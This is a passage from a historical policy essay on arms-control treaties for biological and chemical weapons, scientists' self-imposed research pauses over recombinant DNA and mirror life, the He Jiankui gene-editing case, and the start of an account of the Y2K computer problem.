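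The private reasons were more practical. Diseases take days to disable anyone, the wind can carry germs the wrong way, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried about poorer countries. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that other governments were learning from American research how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

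There was evidence that biological weapons could work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the US programme just when it had reached fruition, and field trials in the 1960s had suggested that such weapons could affect large areas. If they had been useless, there would have been little reason to fear them in other hands. They could be both of little use to the United States and dangerous in other hands only if they added little to a nuclear arsenal but could add a lot to a weak one.

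The United States therefore gave up little with this decision. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and his administration went on using tear gas and herbicides. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council told officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject. Britain had also separated the two in its draft, because biological weapons looked easier to ban. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together, but agreed in 1971 to separate them. By then Nixon had extended his renunciation to toxins, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile.

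### What the 1972 convention requires

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They must also destroy any weapons they have and must not help others get them. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms unknown in 1972. The drawback is that the same culture in the same laboratory can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends.

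The British draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks. Negotiators dropped this, and the final text provides for no inspections, compulsory declarations or permanent organisation. A member that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

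To make up for the lack of inspections, members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures. By 15 April each year, a government should list its main high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In principle, others could then ask why an outbreak had occurred near an undeclared laboratory. But no one checks the reports, and the Soviet Union filed regularly while hiding its weapons programme. The duty to file is also political rather than legal, and before the 2020s fewer than half of members filed in a typical year.

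### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In 1973, a year after signing the BWC, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Wasil and colleagues report that it employed more than 50,000 people, produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its agents for intercontinental missiles. Several people who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

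In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. When the US government asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials again blamed the meat, and the US had no right to visit the site. Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation, thought the Soviet account plausible for much of the 1980s.

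The truth came out only as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. They published these findings in 1994.

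By then defectors had exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, went to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of its most senior officials, moved to the United States in 1992. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to let their experts in, and in January 1991 they visited four sites. The experts saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, but their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. A later agreement to exchange visits broke down in the mid-1990s, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories, which outsiders have still not seen inside.

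### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Gulf War, BWC members asked experts to study ways of checking compliance, and in 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and an organisation to run them. Progress was slow. Diplomats put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on, and a text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has brackets around the deadline for a country's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it and even the word "verification". A year later, the text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) still had brackets around a section on voluntary visits.

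In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text. Wasil and colleagues quote its ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying the protocol would let a cheat "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". If a country had 200 laboratories that could do illegal work and the protocol made it declare 20, inspectors who visited all 20 every year would still miss a programme hidden in one of the other 180. The draft also let a member request an investigation of an undeclared site, but that member would first have to know where to look.

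False alarms were another problem. Suppose that two of 185 members are cheating, and that visits raise suspicions about 60 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest countries. On average, visiting every member would raise suspicions about roughly one cheat and nine honest countries. Inspectors would need much better evidence before anyone could act, and in biology that evidence is hard to get because defensive and offensive research look alike.

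Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, said it only had to make cheating harder and riskier. They also doubted that Washington's stated reasons were its only ones. American drug companies feared that visitors would steal trade secrets, and in September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects that visits might have exposed. Mahley's criticism was reasonable, but it applied only to this protocol, and the United States opposed negotiating any binding replacement. Members did not agree to discuss verification formally again until 2022.

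### An inspectorate for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare any they have, along with the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch.

Checking civilian industry was harder, because many ordinary products are made from the same chemicals as weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, with the strictest rules for those that have almost no peaceful use. Companies that handle chemicals above set amounts report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants to check whether the equipment and records match the declarations, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 visits a year.

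Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused country gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host can still cover sensitive equipment and computer screens, and can negotiate over which rooms to open. No member has ever requested such an inspection, and a government that demanded one and found nothing would embarrass itself for little gain. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but it is hard to know.

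Chemical companies helped to design these rules. Their trade associations advised the negotiators for years, and some companies let officials rehearse inspections in their factories. The industry wanted to protect trade secrets and to distance itself from the firms that had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s. By the time the treaty reached the US Senate in 1997, American manufacturers were lobbying for it. They estimated that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in exports.

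The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) restricts trade with non-members. Members cannot sell them chemicals on the treaty's first list or, since 2000, its second, and must get assurances about how buyers will use those on the third. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, countries that stay out lose more trade as others join. In 2011, 14 years after it took effect, the CWC had 188 members. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 36 years, but CBW Events, which reports on meetings about both treaties, counted only 165 members. Trade probably explains part of the difference, though the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also had staff who could help governments join the CWC. The trade restrictions have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join, as they see membership as a question of security.

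### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, nearly all of them Russian or American. The treaty set a deadline of 2007 for destroying them, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The American delay was partly because residents near the depots feared that incinerators would release poison and persuaded Congress to require other methods at two sites.

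Inspectors checked the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile, and no nuclear treaty has included such checks for warheads. But the inspectors could check only what governments had declared. In March 2018, six months after Russia had destroyed the last of its declared weapons, someone tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The OPCW confirmed which chemical the attackers had used. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

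Syria is a worse failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the treaty and give up its weapons. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war. Yet the Syrian government had kept some of its nerve agent and also dropped chlorine, which anyone can buy legally for treating water. In 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun.

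The OPCW and the United Nations set up a joint team to identify the attackers, but in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. The next year the CWC's members voted to let the OPCW assign blame itself. It found the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, and in April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Any stronger penalty would have depended on the Security Council or on individual governments. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what his government had hidden, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to check.

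Even so, Syria had a far smaller chemical arsenal after 2014 than it would otherwise have had, and armed groups could not capture the chemicals that had left the country. Syria probably joined the treaty mainly because of the threat of air strikes. The treaty supplied the people and procedures needed to carry out the bargain quickly.

### How much did inspection matter?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspection powers were vital to the OPCW, and that the Soviet programme went undetected under the BWC because the treaty relied on governments to report on themselves. The destruction of chemical stockpiles supports their view. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes partly because the other did, and neither would have destroyed the last of its weapons without a way to check that the other was doing the same.

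But comparing how often members broke each treaty may tell us little about inspection, because governments designed the treaties to suit the weapons. Nixon could accept the BWC without inspections because he did not want biological weapons and thought nuclear weapons would deter anyone who cheated. Military planners took chemical weapons more seriously, and Iraq had used them on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, so governments insisted on stronger checks for those. The usefulness of each weapon may therefore have determined both how much governments wanted to cheat and how closely they checked each other.

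The usefulness of these weapons also explains some of what happened later. Well-equipped soldiers can protect themselves against gas, so it works poorly against a modern army but well against civilians in cellars, which is how Syria used it. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang found in 2014 that countries tend to lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. The Soviet Union is a large exception, since it expanded its biological programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

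Other scholars emphasise norms. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that people came to see poison gas as uniquely shameful, to a degree that its military effects could not explain. Governments accused of using it nearly always deny it, which suggests that the stigma matters to them. The response to its use has also changed. Iraq killed up to 5,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 and suffered few consequences, whereas the Damascus gas attack of 2013 nearly led to American air strikes. Gas had not become much more dangerous in those 25 years, but relations with the two governments also differed, since Western countries had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran. It is also difficult to separate the effect of norms from that of military usefulness, because governments can more easily condemn weapons they do not need.

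Ease of concealment better explains why inspection was so much harder to apply to biology. A chemical arsenal large enough for a war fills warehouses, while a government can keep a small sample of a germ and grow more when it wants to. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than either treaty would give them, yet they still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by tracing imports of far more laboratory supplies than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Inspection can work in biology, but governments accepted such extensive inspection only for a country that had just lost a war.

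Russia let inspectors watch it destroy about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but it has never allowed outsiders into its military biological laboratories, and it seems to have kept a small capacity to make nerve agents. The evidence that inspection works is strongest for large stockpiles that a government has decided to give up, and much weaker for small programmes that a government is determined to hide.

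The BWC still has value. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. Richard Guthrie, who wrote it, works with a group that campaigns to strengthen the treaty, and the weapons might have stayed rare anyway. But no government now claims a right to have them, so a government that wants a programme must hide it from other countries and from most of its own officials. The Soviet case shows that a rich police state can do this, but also that the secrecy depends on many people, two of whom revealed the Soviet programme.

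### Five days in December

The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year, while the BWC costs about $2 million a year, including its meetings. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff in the unit that supports the BWC, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The OPCW needs more money because it has plants to inspect, but four people could do little more than organise meetings and circulate reports, even if members wanted them to do more.

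In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, and the convention had 189 members by November 2026, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). The group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that it ran out of time and scheduled another session.

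The draft report would create a body to advise members on new science and another to help poorer countries with peaceful biology. It would not create inspections, but it proposes a further working group on verification. In August the United States questioned whether any arrangement that group produced could be legally binding. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, says members also remain divided over trade. Some want easier access to materials and equipment for peaceful work, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

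By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. That figure overstates how close they were to success. The chairman had set aside several of the hardest questions, such as when decisions should need consensus, and on the first day some delegations refused to confirm wording that diplomats had already accepted in private. None of the agreed text counts unless members accept the whole report. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, but its daily reports also show that the United States was alone in holding out on several points, including whether the European Union could pay into a fund for poorer members.

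UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the last session of the talks for 7 to 11 December 2026. The result will go to a review conference in 2027, and the next one is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie, of CBW Events, thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. The Protocol could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would give nobody grounds to look for a secret programme like the Soviet one.

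## Scientists who paused their own research: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1974, some of the biologists who were learning to move genes from one species to another asked laboratories everywhere to stop part of this work. It had harmed nobody, but they feared that it might create a new disease. The work produced recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers cut out a gene with one enzyme and use another to join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. Bacteria that take up the plasmid copy the gene whenever they divide. In 2024, another group of biologists called for a halt to research that had barely begun on building organisms from mirror-image molecules.

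### The experiment Paul Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to see whether the virus could carry the genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz was also interested in copying the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan through a course Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg asked other colleagues, could not be certain the work was safe, and put it off.

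Berg's decision did not stop anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that a plasmid could carry new genes into *E. coli*, and other laboratories began asking for the plasmid. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of them wanted it for the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. A laboratory that stopped alone gave up a possible discovery and did little to reduce the danger, so laboratories needed to hold back together.

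In June 1973 a majority of the scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) wrote on their behalf, warning that the methods might create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects and asking for a committee to study the problem. The Academy asked Berg to lead one, and his committee published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

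In that letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who joined the moratorium could expect a decision within months.

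### Four levels of containment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They had almost no data on the hazards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed that most work should go ahead despite this, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and the rules would change as knowledge improved.

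The statement described four levels of risk. For minimal risk, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature, ordinary hygiene and a lab coat were enough. For low-risk work, scientists also had to use safety cabinets for anything likely to create a mist and stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, which was then common. Moderate risk covered most work with animal viruses and with DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain hidden viruses. This work required laboratories with negative air pressure, so that air would flow in rather than out, and bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. High-risk laboratories also needed air locks, showers and treatment of all waste.

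The participants agreed to defer experiments that were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Biological barriers were the newest part of the scheme. Air locks can fail and people make mistakes, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it escapes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, included these barriers in its July 1976 guidelines, which gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, EK2 bacteria had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would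 survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

A dense culture of *E. coli* has about a billion bacteria per millilitre. About ten bacteria would survive a one-millilitre spill of an EK2 strain, and about 100,000 would survive a 10-litre spill, which helps explain why the scientists worried about large volumes even with weakened strains.

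### Why laboratories complied

Berg and other organisers later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. This is hard to confirm because nobody kept a register of experiments, but no one has shown that a laboratory broke the moratorium.

Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work and they relied on each other for materials. Cohen asked people who wanted his plasmid to promise not to use it for the experiments that worried him. Most of the money came from a few public funders. In Britain the Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to hold off, and the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States. Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, since they would have had to publish an experiment to get credit for doing it first, and publishing would have revealed that they had broken the pause.

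The participants at Asilomar also had reason to fear the consequences of failing to agree. One evening, lawyers explained how courts and safety regulators might treat a laboratory whose organisms made someone ill, and several accounts describe the session as sobering. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want others to set the rules. He doubted that the same method would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, where people disagreed about values and had more money at stake. Genentech, the first large company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after the meeting.

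Once the guidelines existed, the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco still broke them by using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, while racing to copy the rat insulin gene. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The scientists avoided national legislation, but they came closer to it than the usual story suggests. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, which is true of Congress but not of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. The city council there stopped the riskier experiments for several months from July 1976 and then passed its own ordinance. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH and oversaw the guidelines, describes about five years of angry public argument after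 Asilomar.

### How the rules loosened

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated. Infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. Molecular biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom produce a working protein in them, harmful or not.

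NIH scientists also tested the original fear fairly directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), published twenty years after Asilomar, reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

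### Was there a catastrophe to prevent?

Critics complained from the start that the agenda at Asilomar was too narrow, because it left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, because the meeting was short and they thought it premature to discuss speculative, distant applications when scientists were about to do the risky experiments. This is a good answer about altering human genes, which no one could yet do, but a weaker one about weapons, because the Soviet Union was already setting up the secret programme that later used these methods, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

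Another complaint, made by Senator Edward Kennedy, was that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Berg answers that they won the public's trust by raising the alarm against their own interests and letting reporters watch them argue. The scientists deserve credit for stopping, but at Asilomar they were also deciding when they could start again, and the laboratory technicians and neighbours who would share the risk had no vote.

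The most damaging criticism is that the danger never existed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, opposed strict rules at Asilomar. Berg later accepted that those who saw no risk had been right, because by then scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. If 300 million experiments produced no serious accident, we can be 95 per cent confident that the average risk of one was below about one in 100 million per experiment.

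That average is weak evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which scientists did rarely or under strict rules. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, had made it kill even vaccinated mice. So recombinant DNA can make a germ more dangerous, but mousepox already caused disease, and the first fears were mostly about harmless bacteria becoming dangerous.

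There is unusually good evidence about what would have happened if Berg's committee had not stopped these experiments in 1974. A few laboratories would probably have put tumour virus DNA into *E. coli* that year, and the polyoma tests suggest that nothing much would have happened. Asilomar therefore should not count as a prevented catastrophe, though it is evidence that scientists can stop and restart their work together. The pause may still have been sensible, because nobody knew in 1974 how the experiments would turn out and it delayed most researchers by only a few months, although the strict rules that followed held up some virus research for several years.

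### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, and ordinary life could not evolve into one, because evolution would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell. Several had previously hoped to make one. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the first author, had worked towards it with a US government grant. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that most of the group were sceptical of the risks until they examined them in detail. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article.

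Their main concern is that mirror bacteria might grow unchecked in people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

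"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" also rejects a safeguard that Asilomar relied on, which was to use organisms designed to die outside the laboratory. A mirror bacterium designed this way might evolve to survive outside or escape through human error, and once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguards or copy the method. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but not whole ecosystems. The benefits of a living mirror cell look small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without one.

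The group recommends that funders not support attempts to create mirror bacteria, that governments consider new laws, and that nobody make certain key components. It wants research on individual mirror molecules, and most research on synthetic cells, to continue. Some of that research also makes a mirror organism easier to build, so the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable work would need policing.

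The scientists have time to work out the details only if the technology is still many years away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be hard. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives 10 to 30 years.

Supporters of a halt have met several times since the article appeared, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) reports that another conference took place in Singapore in September 2026, and that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that year of potentially catastrophic consequences. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

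Governments have been much slower to act. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response. Public funders could refuse grants without waiting for a law, but this would not bind private donors or laboratories in other countries.

The same month, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. RAND argued that gradual regulation would offer little protection because containment might become impossible after the first successful experiment, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. The scientists at Asilomar could start with strict rules and relax them after doing the experiments. With mirror life, scientists can test how immune cells respond to mirror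 molecules, but they can't observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one.

RAND also wants the United States to work with China from the start and to avoid secrecy, which could make each country suspect the other of building a weapon. This seems right, but cooperation will be difficult if either government comes to believe mirror bacteria could be a usable weapon.

### Doubts about the warning

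Some chemists think the warning came too early. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear that it would eventually lead to computer crime. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, has argued that a mirror organism is still very remote and that restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules. He mostly objects to how far the restrictions might reach, and Adamala and colleagues also want that work to continue.

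Others question the biology. According to KZ24 News, British scientific advisers noted that the reversed molecules could help a bacterium avoid immune defences but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Most natural nutrients also have the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, so it might grow slowly in the wild. A mirror bacterium could therefore turn out to be harmless, but that isn't a strong case for building one, since the possible loss is so large and the benefits are available by other means.

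### One scientist in Shenzhen

A professional norm is most fragile when one person can break it. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought no one should even consider altering genes that children would inherit without proof of clear benefit and complete safety. In 2015, after new tools had made such editing much easier, an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

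He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, proceeded anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had a safer way to stop such fathers infecting their children. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born the following year. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and nobody knows how they will affect the children's health.

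Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some advised against them, but none spoke out publicly. Colleagues could have warned the authorities before the pregnancies began, but the norm restricted only their own work, and they had no obvious place to report someone else's.

Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Berg, by then in his nineties, joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a worldwide moratorium, while some leading scientists preferred to set strict conditions for future use. In 2023 another international summit said heritable human genome editing remained unacceptable for the time being. No other scientist has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby, but the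 norm is under pressure again. In 2025 professional societies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium while American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

Scientists could repair this norm because the harm stopped with three children. Mirror life is a weakest-link problem, because one breach might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each capable laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of creating a mirror organism, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1 per cent a year with ten laboratories and nearly 10 per cent with 100. Keeping the work difficult and expensive, as Adamala and colleagues recommend, limits the number of capable laboratories, so it matters as much as persuading most scientists not to try.

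### How real a danger has to seem

Scientists who paused their own research had usually seen something that made the danger easy to imagine. Before Pollack telephoned Berg, researchers had found SV40 in batches of polio vaccine, and many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus. Berg also discussed his plans with NIH scientists in a building named after colleagues who had died of infections they caught at work. The escape of a tumour virus from a laboratory would therefore have differed little from things that had already happened.

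The physicist Leo Szilard had a harder time persuading colleagues to keep research secret when the danger was less obvious. In 1933 he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy and tried to keep the idea secret, but few colleagues took it seriously. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, he persuaded several physicists to withhold their results. A French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published in the spring of 1939, and the effort collapsed. American journals began holding back such papers only in 1940, when Europe was already at war.

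AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe problem at least a decade ahead, without wide scientific concern or feedback on whether their solution was working. It examined 20 leads and found no clear example. On a scale of 0 to 10 for such foresight, it gave Szilard 7.2 and Asilomar 5.7. Asilomar scored lower partly because the hazard discussed there could already have occurred. One researcher made the ratings after about half an hour on each new case, so small differences mean little. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared genetic engineering with nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and emphasised agreement on norms. Scientists are unlikely to agree on a norm for preventing a danger that most of them consider far-fetched.

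Mirror life is a partial exception, since no accident or near-miss preceded the warning. A long technical analysis persuaded scientists who had wanted to build the organism themselves, which suggests that a detailed argument can sometimes take the place of a warning event. It helped that the scientists were experts in the relevant biology and that few of them had much work to give up.

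## The Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had an exact date because many computers stored the year as two digits. At midnight on 31 December 1999, the stored year would go from 99 to 00, and computers might treat the new year as 1900. The economist Edward Yardeni was among those who feared a recession, and in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) he told readers to "prepare for the worst". Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

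### Two digits for the year

Programmers in the 1960s stored only the last two digits of the year because computer memory was expensive and few expected their programs to last until 2000. To work out the age of someone born in 1960, a program subtracted 60 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 this correctly gave 99 − 60, or 39. In 2000 it would give 00 − 60, or −60, and the program might stop with an error, or ignore the minus sign and treat a 40-year-old as 60.

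Programs that compared dates had the same problem, since 00 comes before 99. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's Y2K work, repeats a story in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Leap years also caused errors. Century years are usually not leap years, but 2000 was, because it is divisible by 400. Programmers who assumed that every fourth year was a leap year still got 2000 right, but some applied the exception for century years without the rule about 400 and treated 2000 as an ordinary year.

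Faults were harder to find in embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, factory machines and power stations. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

### Repair and testing

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, so that the program calculated 2000 − 1960 and got 40. Programmers then also had to change the stored data and every other program that used it.

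A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits but changed how the program read them. It might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Programs that exchanged data had to use the same cut-off, or one would read 25 as 1925 and another as 2025. With a cut-off of 20, the method also misread birth years before 1920 and only postponed the problem until 2020. Many companies bought new systems instead. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more.

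Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. When the carmaker Chrysler did this at a plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers did not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Such tests are unusually direct evidence of what would have happened without repairs, but each covered only one system and did not show how well people would have coped.

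### Getting everyone to finish on time

Free riding was less of a problem for Y2K than for ozone, because each organisation got most of the benefit of its own repairs. But a bank that had fixed all its software still needed electricity, telephones and usable data from other banks, so Y2K was partly a coordination problem. The deadline helped because no government could postpone it.

In a British survey in May 1995, 70 per cent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were. Auditors did much to change this. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that their accounts might not be approved unless they showed that their essential systems would keep working. Insurers began excluding Y2K losses from their policies, and American regulators took action against stockbrokers who did not report on their readiness.

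American companies were wary of sharing test results, because a mistaken statement could lead to a lawsuit and cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. A law passed in October 1998 limited their liability for statements made in good faith and eased the antitrust worry. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes how the banking, power and telephone industries then published reports on each other's readiness.

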